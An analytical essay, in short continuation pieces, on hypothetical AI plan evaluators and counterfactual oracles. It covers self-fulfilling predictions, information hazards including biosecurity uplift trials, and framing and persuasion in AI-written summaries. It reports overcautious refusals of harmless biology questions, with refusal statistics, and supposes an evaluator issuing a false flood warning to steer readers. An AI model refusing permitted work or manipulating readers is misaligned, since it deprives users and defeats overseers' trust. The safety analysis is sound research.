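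In a test of the design, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, when nobody reads the prediction, the companies earn baseline profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read the prediction, investors and consumers react, and the company earns 70 per cent of its baseline profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but error remained when people read the predictions. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 gets a prediction of 6 and then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

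If a company's baseline profit is *b*, a forecast of *b* would be exactly right if nobody read it. Once people read it, the profit becomes 1.3*b*, so the forecast is wrong by 0.3*b*. The average of *b*² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1, and more training will not reduce it. A forecast that came true after publication would have to be 1.75*b*, because 0.7*b* + 0.6 × 1.75*b* = 1.75*b*. The oracle is deliberately designed to have no incentive to find that number.

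The reaction in this experiment does no damage, since it raises every profit above zero. Suppose instead that lenders cut off any company whose published forecast is below 5, and that the company then fails. The oracle would still forecast profits of 0 to 4 for the five weakest companies, because that is what they earn when nobody reads the forecast. Publishing any of these forecasts would bankrupt the company it describes, while the oracle's training error stayed at zero.

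*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a milder version of the same idea for systems that judge whether treatment is futile. Such a system could give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions had influenced, so that it learns less from its own self-fulfilling predictions. A counterfactual oracle gives those outcomes no weight. Neither approach helps the patient whose doctor is reading the current prediction.

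Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moves the erasures into the oracle's model of the world. This oracle picks the answer that would score best in an imaginary planning world, where people always see a blank screen, and then displays that answer on a real screen. No one has to hide real answers, but the oracle has to learn what happens after a blank screen from records that contain no blank screens. Holtman suggests using records of times when people got the answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. Holtman also observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. A blank-screen oracle suits this purpose because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw the warning.

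However, predicting a world without readers does not guarantee consequence-blindness. Rubi and Johannes compare this to asking someone who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress friends in the real one.

Using several counterfactual oracles together can also bring back self-confirming answers. Suppose two firms each ask their own oracle about the same company. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer but everyone will read the other's. If profits follow the rule from the 26-company experiment, the best answer for each is 0.7*b* plus 0.6 times the other's answer. Both answers can meet this condition only if each oracle forecasts 1.75*b*, the self-confirming figure that neither would have given alone.

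### Side effects without a motive

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a general test for incentives of this kind. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its score. For example, a program that selects social media posts to maximise clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions, because the posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. The paper proposes scoring the posts by the clicks they would get if users kept their original opinions. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to the score, but the posts still affect opinions.

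A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) illustrates what removing the motive to influence readers achieves. A program suggests five posts in turn, and a user who declines a suggestion leaves the site. Users have a 50 per cent chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a first panda post, but those who read it come to like pandas and click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts just under 1. A program that counts the effect of changed opinions shows pandas. A program that ignores this effect calculates its score using a 40 per cent chance for every panda post, so it shows cats. But if every available post changes people's opinions, the program will change them whatever it shows.

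Farquhar and colleagues extend this approach to systems that make many decisions in a row. Their path-specific objectives score an action as if some protected part of the world stayed as it would have been under a default action. They intend this for "delicate" parts of the world, where good outcomes are hard to specify and deliberate harm is easy. In one of their examples, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. A path-specific objective scores the agent as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if this agent knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path.

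In a plan evaluator, the protected part would be the reader's state of mind, and the default would be saying nothing. Karnofsky's loop also removes the causal path that runs through the reader's state of mind.

Armstrong and Gorman show that such a cut can fail to remove the manipulation. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one. The designers then change the program to predict sales as if the player's opinion of the mace had not changed. But a player who watches a mace in use also learns how to use one. This knowledge and the inflated opinion always occur together in the program's data, so the program cannot determine which of them leads players to buy maces. If it attributes the sales to the knowledge, it will go on matching new players with mace carriers. A plan evaluator that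 learned from records of earlier recommendations could have the same problem.

An evaluator with no motive to influence readers can still affect them as a side effect of stating a plan. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a delicate but stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

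In one of their own simulations, users' preferences lacked this stability. A program recommended articles to simulated users, who by assumption grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. More accurate recommendations speed up the drift as a side effect, because they show people the same topics more often.

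Whether readers are stable in this sense probably depends on the kind of influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and meet influences from many directions. They add that a single example can prove a system unstable, while stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree. A text that nobody wrote to persuade will seldom overturn a reader's convictions. But readers may learn a method from any clear and correct description of it, whatever the reason for the description, and a plan must be clear and correct for people to use it. Readers who follow a fixed rule, like a hospital with a survival threshold, are less stable still, because every number on the wrong side of the threshold changes what they do.

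### When good plans are hazardous to state

The one-in-a-million estimate for a blind evaluator was based on the assumption that a text's danger is unrelated to the plan's execution value. If good plans tend to be more dangerous to state, searching for them will also tend to select dangerous texts, even though the search doesn't reward danger.

Suppose that across all plans, execution value and the harm of stating the plan both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *r*. If the top plan's execution value is *k* standard deviations above average, the expected harm of stating it is *r* · *k* standard deviations above average. The best of 1,000 plans is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. If *r* is 0.3, the expected harm of stating the top plan is about 1 standard deviation above average for 1,000 plans and 1.5 for a million.

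A longer search also finds better plans, so it can still be worthwhile. With *f* as the chance of full execution, and partial execution worth nothing, each extra standard deviation of execution value changes the average delivery value by

*f* · (standard deviation of execution value) − *r* · (standard deviation of harm)

If the two standard deviations are equal, longer searches lower the average delivery value whenever *r* is larger than *f*. If *r* is 0.3 and one reader in ten carries out the plan, an evaluator that searched less would do more good.

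The correlation need not be positive. Washing one's hands, for example, is an excellent plan that is harmless to state. But a plan that achieves a great deal may have to describe powerful methods that other people could use for other ends. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. They call such cases incentivised side effects and leave them to future work, so there is no measured value of *r* to put into the formula. Until there is, designers cannot assume that removing the motive makes harmful texts rare.

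### Predicting readers' reactions without scoring them

A system can leave delivery effects out of its predictions, predict them without letting them affect its choice, or score them. For example, for the town that wants protection from floods, rebuilding the dam has the higher execution value, but raising the river banks is the better plan to release because of the risks of a half-built dam and of sabotage.

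An evaluator that does not predict delivery effects recommends the dam and has no information about the danger. One that predicts these effects without scoring them produces the same ranking, so it also recommends the dam. But if someone asks what will happen after the town reads the plan, it can describe the half-built dam and the saboteur. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to forecast the effects of its own outputs in this way, including deployed ones, without choosing those outputs for their effects.

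A system that scores delivery effects recommends raising the banks, which is better for the town. But the same calculation applies to wording. Suppose a false warning of an imminent flood would raise the chance that the town finishes the banks from 0.6 to 0.8, with a 0.2 chance that it raises only some of them. The delivery value of the plan for the banks rises from 47 to 56 + 4 − 1 = 59, so the system issues the false warning. Rewarding the system for its users' eventual satisfaction does not reliably prevent this. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that an expert whose reward is proportional to the resulting utility will choose the best action, but that this approach can fail when outcomes change what the decision maker values or their ability to report it honestly.

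A capable evaluator will probably be able to predict how readers will react to its plans, whether or not its designers want it to. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that does not know it exists, since it could not plan around its own influence. But they doubt that designers can reliably remove this knowledge, because an oracle might infer its own existence from as little as the fact that machines can make predictions. Removing it is harder still for a planner that has to predict governments and markets, where people constantly read plans and react to them. Safety therefore depends on whether the evaluator's predictions of readers' reactions affect its choice. If they do not, the evaluator has no motive to manipulate anyone, but it will release the plan for the dam even when it predicts the sabotage, unless a separate check uses that prediction to stop it.

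## Dangerous knowledge contained in a good plan

A person who wants to sabotage the dam in the flood example needs only one true statement from the plan, about where a small charge would breach it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information is true, checking a plan for mistakes does not remove the hazard. A better evaluator makes fewer mistakes, so more of what it displays will work for anyone who tries it, including people its designers never had in mind.

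### What a plan can give away

Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details. For example, a museum's plan for moving a painting may include the hour at which the guards change shift, which could be all a thief needs. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. If a supermarket's plan for a sale mentions that customers could combine two vouchers and pay nothing, readers can work out the rest from that one sentence. Bostrom adds that showing that something is possible can itself make others more likely to succeed in copying it. A hypothetical plan evaluator shows that something is possible whenever it displays a high-scoring plan for something new, because a high score is a prediction that the plan would work.

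Removing the details from a plan may protect less than it seems to. Developers of some biological AI tools publish only part of their methods and data, sometimes to limit misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such tools from limited information. As agents get better at this, people can use them to recover more of what a partial description leaves out.

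An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. The quiet lane past the school is on every map, but the driver's colleagues started using it only after the route planner singled it out for her. A template hazard comes from offering a model to copy. Bostrom's examples include a firm's processes and organisational structure, which a competitor may imitate. A fraudster could use a charity's plan for a door-to-door collection, with its badges, script and receipts, just as well as the charity could.

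Execution value includes none of these effects. They belong in *S*, the part of delivery value that does not come from the intended reader carrying out the plan. As a rough estimate, the contribution of dangerous knowledge to *S* is

−*n* · *w* · *u* · *H*

where *n* is the number of people the text reaches, *w* the share of them who would try to misuse it, *u* the amount by which the text raises such a person's chance of success, and *H* the harm that a success does. Researchers call *u* uplift. Suppose that a plan reaches 10,000 people, that one in 1,000 would misuse it, and that the text raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points. That makes 0.2 extra successes on average. If each does 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 200, which outweighs the benefit of a plan worth 100 even if people are certain to carry it out. The loss grows with every additional reader, while the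 benefit often doesn't, because one government or company carries out the plan however many people have seen it.

### A repair plan that explains the flaw

Plans for defence show the problem most clearly, since describing what needs protecting also tells attackers what to target. Suppose a company has 1,000 electronic locks with the same hidden flaw and asks an evaluator how to prevent burglaries. The top-ranked plan is to replace the locks' control boards, 20 a week for 50 weeks, and it explains the flaw so that technicians can check their work. Once burglars know about the flaw, each lock that still has it costs the company $100 a week. If the evaluator releases nothing, burglars will discover the flaw in week 150, and the company will scrap all the locks in week 200.

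Under silence, the company loses $100 a week on each of 1,000 locks for 50 weeks, or $5 million. If it carries out the plan and nobody has read the text, it finishes the repairs long before burglars discover the flaw and loses nothing. The execution value is therefore $5 million, ignoring the cost of the boards.

Now suppose the text leaks to burglars on the first day. If the company carries out the repairs, an average of 500 locks have the flaw over the 50 weeks, and the loss is $2.5 million, which is still better than silence. But if the company decides the repairs are too expensive, burglars can exploit all 1,000 locks for 200 weeks. The loss is then $20 million, $15 million worse than silence.

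Let *f* be the chance that the company carries out the plan in full, and suppose that it otherwise rejects it. With *L* for the chance of a leak, and amounts in millions of dollars,

delivery value = 5*f* − *L* · (2.5*f* + 15(1 − *f*))

At *f* = 0.8 this is 4 − 5*L*, so releasing the plan does good unless the chance of a leak is above 80 per cent. At *f* = 0.5 it is 2.5 − 8.75*L*, so withholding the plan is better once the chance of a leak reaches 29 per cent. The evaluator's score is $5 million in every case.

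The evaluator may even rank the more dangerous plan higher. In a rival plan, technicians swap the boards without learning why, so they botch one board in 100. Ten locks keep the flaw, and the company loses $50,000 after week 150. This plan scores $4.95 million, so the evaluator ranks it below the plan that explains the flaw. Suppose that *f* is 0.8, that the chance of a leak is 50 per cent, and that burglars learn nothing from a text without the explanation. Releasing the evaluator's choice is then worth $1.5 million, while releasing the rival plan is worth $3.96 million.

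Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. Searching longer for the best repair also means searching longer for the worst flaw. This is a reason to expect that, at least among defensive plans, those that would do more good also tend to do more harm when stated.

Carrying out the plan would often partly reveal the flaw anyway. Bostrom describes how a country develops new weapons and tactics, the enemy observes them or steals the blueprints, and the country ends up fighting its own inventions. He suggests that the United States might do well not to push the development of weapons that disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do. A hypothetical plan evaluator can handle such cases because it counts what the execution reveals among the results of the execution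 and lowers the plan's score accordingly.

The text can still do additional harm by revealing the flaw earlier. Suppose burglars buy discarded boards and work out the flaw in week 25 of the repairs, when 500 locks still have it. The company loses $625,000 before the last lock is safe, and execution value falls to $4.375 million. If the text leaks on the first day, the company loses $2.5 million, of which $1.875 million is due to the text. If the company rejects the plan, there are no discarded boards to study, so the whole $15 million loss is due to the text.

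### Knowledge that is already public

One objection is that much of what a plan contains may already be in libraries or on the internet, so only the marginal effect of repeating it counts. This is correct as far as it goes, and neither delivery value nor *u* includes what a person would have found out anyway. If every burglar already knows about the flaw, the company loses $20 million if nothing is said and $2.5 million if the repairs are made. Execution value is then $17.5 million, and a leak adds no loss.

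But information can be public without having reached the people who would misuse it. Perhaps an engineer described the flaw in a conference paper years ago, and the burglars in the original example won't find it until week 150. A leak on the first day then does just as much damage as before, even though the flaw was already public. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a huge search, and anyone who draws attention to the most potent options shortens it. A planner's output is the result of such a search, so leaking it can shorten the adversary's.

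Collecting scattered information also takes time and skill. When the AI developer Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to test whether its model Claude Mythos Preview could help with biological weapons, they consistently noted that it could reduce weeks of reading across disciplines to a single session. The median expert thought it saved meaningful time. The experts also found it overconfident and poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones, a weakness that a reliable plan evaluator would not have.

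The size of the marginal effect depends on the reader and the task. The best way to measure it is to give some people an AI model and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare the results.

### How much text helps a novice in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy research. Participants received goals but no instructions,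 and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily account for this difference. However, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In a statistical model that pools the tasks, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

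So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the three core tasks, they estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying this to the internet group's 6.6 per cent gives a *u* of about 2 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 9. This figure doesn't measure the effect on a real attack, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous procedure.

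METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that includes one of the trial's senior authors, reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of current risk. It also warns that such a trial may understate how much AI can help people who have had more time to learn to use it. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have used pictures to diagnose problems.

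A natural explanation for the low success rates is that text can't teach manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which supports this. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method of joining them before they started work at the bench. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, and only 12 of them went on to succeed. Many had requested wrong pieces as well, however. According to their notebooks, only 29 used a workable combination of pieces and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 per cent. (The others might have failed at the bench too, even with good advice.)

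Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. People would want a plan evaluator in order to get plans that work, so if wrong advice protected the world from some of the novices in this trial, an accurate planner would remove that protection. But the planner isn't rewarded for explaining the steps that beginners get wrong, so a novice may still be unable to use a correct plan.

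Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much a lack of practical experience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that it offers little protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder for beginners.

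### Help with work on a computer

Text helps much more when the work consists of reading, reasoning and writing code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it.

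With AI, accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices with AI scored 0.277 and those without it 0.051. Experts, who had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question, scored 0.222. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so these figures understate how much the models' text could have helped a reader who made full use of it. Almost 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

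The exception was a long virology task for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper at the start. Participants without AI scored 0.582 and those with it scored 0.534, which is no meaningful difference. This is the study's best evidence for the marginal-effect objection, since AI added nothing measurable once people had the right document. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help. But the result also suggests that much of AI's help lies in finding the right document. A plan that names the right method gives its readers that help, even if everything in it was published years ago.

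*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. So someone who reads a plan can probably reuse a dangerous design, calculation or choice of target more easily than a dangerous manual procedure.

Both studies used models from 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a small trial with Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used the model made an average of 4.3 such mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model. They also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. None of them produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic notes that even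 a perfect one would be hard for experts to carry out.

Two months later, Anthropic described a planning exercise with Claude Mythos 5 on a beneficial problem in plant disease. Teams of general biologists did better overall than teams with specialists in the field. Graders estimated that two people had produced in two days what would normally take 40 to 95 working days. Experts judged only the plans, and nobody has tested the resulting designs in a laboratory, so whether they would work is unknown. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test questions are no longer informative about the newest models. Recent progress has been mostly on the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. *u* has therefore probably risen since 2025, at least for work on paper, but nobody knows by how much for laboratory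 work. METR would like to see trials like Hong and colleagues' about twice a year.

### What silence costs

Keeping knowledge from people also does harm. Delivery value already includes this harm, since withholding a plan means losing whatever good it would have done. In the lock example, with an 80 per cent chance of full execution and a 50 per cent chance of a leak, silence would cost the company an average of $1.5 million, a loss that someone who considered only the burglars would miss.

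Current AI models often withhold useful answers without making anyone safer. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher put a colleague's question about a method for treating clinical samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download, answered in under four minutes for five cents, and the colleague, an expert on the subject, graded the answer 85 per cent. This was one question graded by one person, but it illustrates how the marginal-effect objection also applies to refusals, since refusing a question that another model will answer inconveniences honest users without protecting anyone.

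The biosecurity group SecureBio measures such refusals with 542 expert-written questions on topics ranging from the most dangerous to the harmless. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one of Anthropic's models answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless questions until early November 2026, when that figure jumped to about 57 per cent.

Concealing an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If an evaluator displays its second-best plan with a note that the best one is too dangerous to show, readers learn that a better plan exists and that it is powerful.

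Zhang and colleagues faced this choice with their own study. They recognised that reporting how much AI helps novices could itself be an attention hazard, but decided that concealing it would make it harder to develop safeguards. They published overall results and left out anything that a reader could use as instructions. A planner can't always leave such details out, because people need instructions to carry out the plan.

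Zhang and colleagues also observed that plausible but wrong answers often hinder people more than refusals do. People recognise a refusal and look for the information elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer can make them more confident while they waste their time. An evaluator that acted on this observation would display plans it predicted would fail, choosing them for their effect on what readers do. That would be outcome-steering, and users with good intentions could no longer trust its plans either.

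## Misleading wording when nobody intends to mislead

A text can also harm readers if it is true and contains no dangerous knowledge but misleads them about what they are choosing. A hypothetical plan evaluator that gives all wordings of a plan the same score would not favor a fair wording over a slanted one. The wording people read may instead depend on habits the system learned from human text, training on users' approval, or the rule its designers wrote for summaries.

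### Six hundred lives, described twice

Which of two accurate descriptions people read can change what they choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Another 155 students were given the same options described in terms of deaths: under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain programme.

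Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to people's tendency to avoid risks when outcomes look like gains and to take risks when they look like losses. They also saw it among university teachers and doctors. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have replicated the effect many times. *CogBias* (2026) describes it as robust but moderate in size, so a swing of 50 points is probably unusual.

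Suppose an evaluator finds a version of the gamble with a 35 per cent chance of saving everyone. It saves 210 people on average, so it ranks above the programme that saves 200 for certain. If officials would have chosen the certain programme under silence, the gamble's execution value is 10 lives, and the evaluator scores it 10 however it is described. But if officials respond as the students did, its delivery value depends on the description. They have a 28 per cent chance of choosing the gamble when it is described by how many people would survive, which gives a delivery value of 2.8 lives, and a 78 per cent chance when it is described by how many would die, which gives 7.8 lives.

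A designer might want the evaluator to pick the description worth 7.8. That would be outcome-steering, and it would work just as well for a plan the evaluator had wrongly ranked first. If the true chance of saving everyone is 30 per cent, the gamble saves only 180 people on average. In that case, the less effective description leads to 5.6 fewer people being saved on average, and the more effective one leads to 15.6 fewer.

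It is also hard to say which description is fair. Tversky and Kahneman observe that even when people see both versions of the disease problem, it is not obvious which of their two preferences they should give up. A report can at least state that 200 people will live and 400 will die, so that readers notice the conflict. People who see only one description normally don't know that another would have changed their minds, although they wouldn't want their choices to depend on the wording.

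Some frames are harder to spot than a switch from survivors to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of a hypothetical vaccine that lowers the risk of a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. People found it less attractive when told that it worked in half of all cases than when told that it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains with identical symptoms. A planner that recommended this vaccine could truthfully use either description.

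### Habits learned from other people's text

Karnofsky's loop includes a report function but doesn't specify how it words its reports. Today a designer would probably use a language model, which picks up human habits from the human text it learns from. *CogBias* cites two studies from 2024 that found framing effects in language models comparable to those in people, and sometimes stronger ones in models trained to follow instructions. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested models by asking for advice in high-stakes situations, with the same probability stated as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed category in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4 per cent). Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain" rather than between yes and no. Putting the probabilities into a standard form cut such changes from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent.

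That experiment measured how frames affect a model's own advice. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change the frame of what they pass on. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and another model labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.9 per cent of cases. With the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models mostly toned down praise. In about 6 per cent of cases, the summary also leaned noticeably towards the beginning of the original. A planner that did the same could drop a warning because it came late in the calculation.

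A later release from the same university, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that 26.5 per cent of summaries were altered and that people were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary than after reading the original review. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, the study had 70 participants, and 84 per cent of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, but the researchers had looked for extreme examples, such as clearly negative reviews that a model had turned into positive ones. Even if every altered summary were that extreme and pushed in the same direction, the average effect would be 0.265 × 32, or about 8.5 points. The true average is presumably much smaller.

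Learned habits can improve a text. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles. The summaries removed political bias, anger and fear far more often than they added them, and the source articles supported about 83 per cent of the summaries' sentences. Calm wording improves a summary of a sensational article, but in a report on a dangerous plan it could make the danger sound smaller than it is.

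In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, and that the gap was largest for poorly rated hotels and hotels with few reviews. If reports on plans had the same bias, they would exaggerate the merits of the weakest plans most. That would matter for a planner like Karnofsky's, which reports its top-ranked plan even when every plan is bad.

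The most direct evidence that unplanned wording influences readers' opinions comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The study had 1,912 people read accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and a student protest movement of 1968. Some accounts came from Wikipedia and others from the language model GPT-4o. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, Karell says that the AI's accounts could influence opinions even when they were accurate and nobody had prompted the model to persuade. He calls the effects modest but thinks they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

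Layout and wording both influence readers, and the evaluator's score includes neither effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately slanted the summaries in search results on four debated topics, stressing either benefits or harms. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the side the summary took. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle.

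### Training on approval

Designers who want readable reports may ask users to rate them and then train the system on the ratings. The wording is then scored separately by how it affects the reader, so the loop's assurance against manipulation no longer holds. Consequence-invariant training rules out such ratings for the same reason.

People's ratings of a conversation partner are a poor guide to the partner's accuracy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had members of the public chat about policy with an AI or a person and then rate their partner. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. When the researchers limited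 the AI to short, slow messages, ratings of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Training on ratings like these would do little to steer a system toward true claims over false ones, and might lead it to make more of both.

A designer can ask raters whether the text matches the calculation behind it instead of whether they like it. This works as long as somebody can follow the calculation.

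### What counts as a good summary

In his argument about AI tools, Armstrong pointed out that a plan to kill everyone would not be labelled that way on the screen. It would appear as steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, or simply as commands to type. The operators could not judge the plan from these steps, so they would depend on the summary, and the criterion for a good summary would have to ensure safety, as a safe utility function does in an agent.

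Suppose a summary counts as good if people in the future would agree that it was. Armstrong wrote that, depending on what "agree" means, the plan that scores best could be one that kills everyone under the summary "cure all humans". It could also be a plan to turn the tool into an agent that rewires people's minds until they agree. Any criterion based on readers' reactions has this weakness, because it gives a high score to whatever produces the reaction.

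These examples apply only to a system that searches for the summary that will be best received. A report function that fills in a fixed template doesn't do this, but its designers still have to list what a summary must contain. Armstrong expected them to forget things, such as human autonomy and the company of genuine equals, and thought that whatever was missing from the definition would get "ruthlessly suppressed".

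A simple rule shows how this could happen. Let the rule give each fact a weight *w* for its importance and charge a cost *c* for each word, to keep the summary short. A fact that takes *l* words to state gets in only if

*w* > *c* · *l*

A fact that nobody thought to list has a weight of zero, so the best-scoring summary leaves it out, however much it matters. The summary can then mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) similarly says that political arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

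The summary is also likely to omit what the utility function ignores, because the same people often write both the summary rule and the utility function. Suppose a care home asks how to prevent flu. The utility function counts only infections and costs, and the top-ranked plan keeps residents alone in their rooms all winter. The summary rule covers infections, costs and dates, and the resulting summary describes the central step as "reduced contact between residents". Karnofsky expected readers to catch a bad utility function by inspecting its results, but this summary doesn't tell them that residents would be isolated.

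Armstrong saw no easy way to test a summary rule. People asked to pick the best of several summaries cannot choose well without knowing what the summaries describe. Designers can practise on toy problems, but good results there do not guarantee good summaries of plans that affect the whole future. He allowed that spot checks would help a little. They should help much more when experts can read the full plan, since an hour with the care home's complete plan would reveal the locked doors. His argument is strongest for plans that experts cannot read in full, which are the ones people would most want a superhuman planner to make.

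### How far a text can move opinion

Experiments on deliberate persuasion give some idea of how strong these effects could become. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI increased the amount people donated to a charity from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

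The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. The AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

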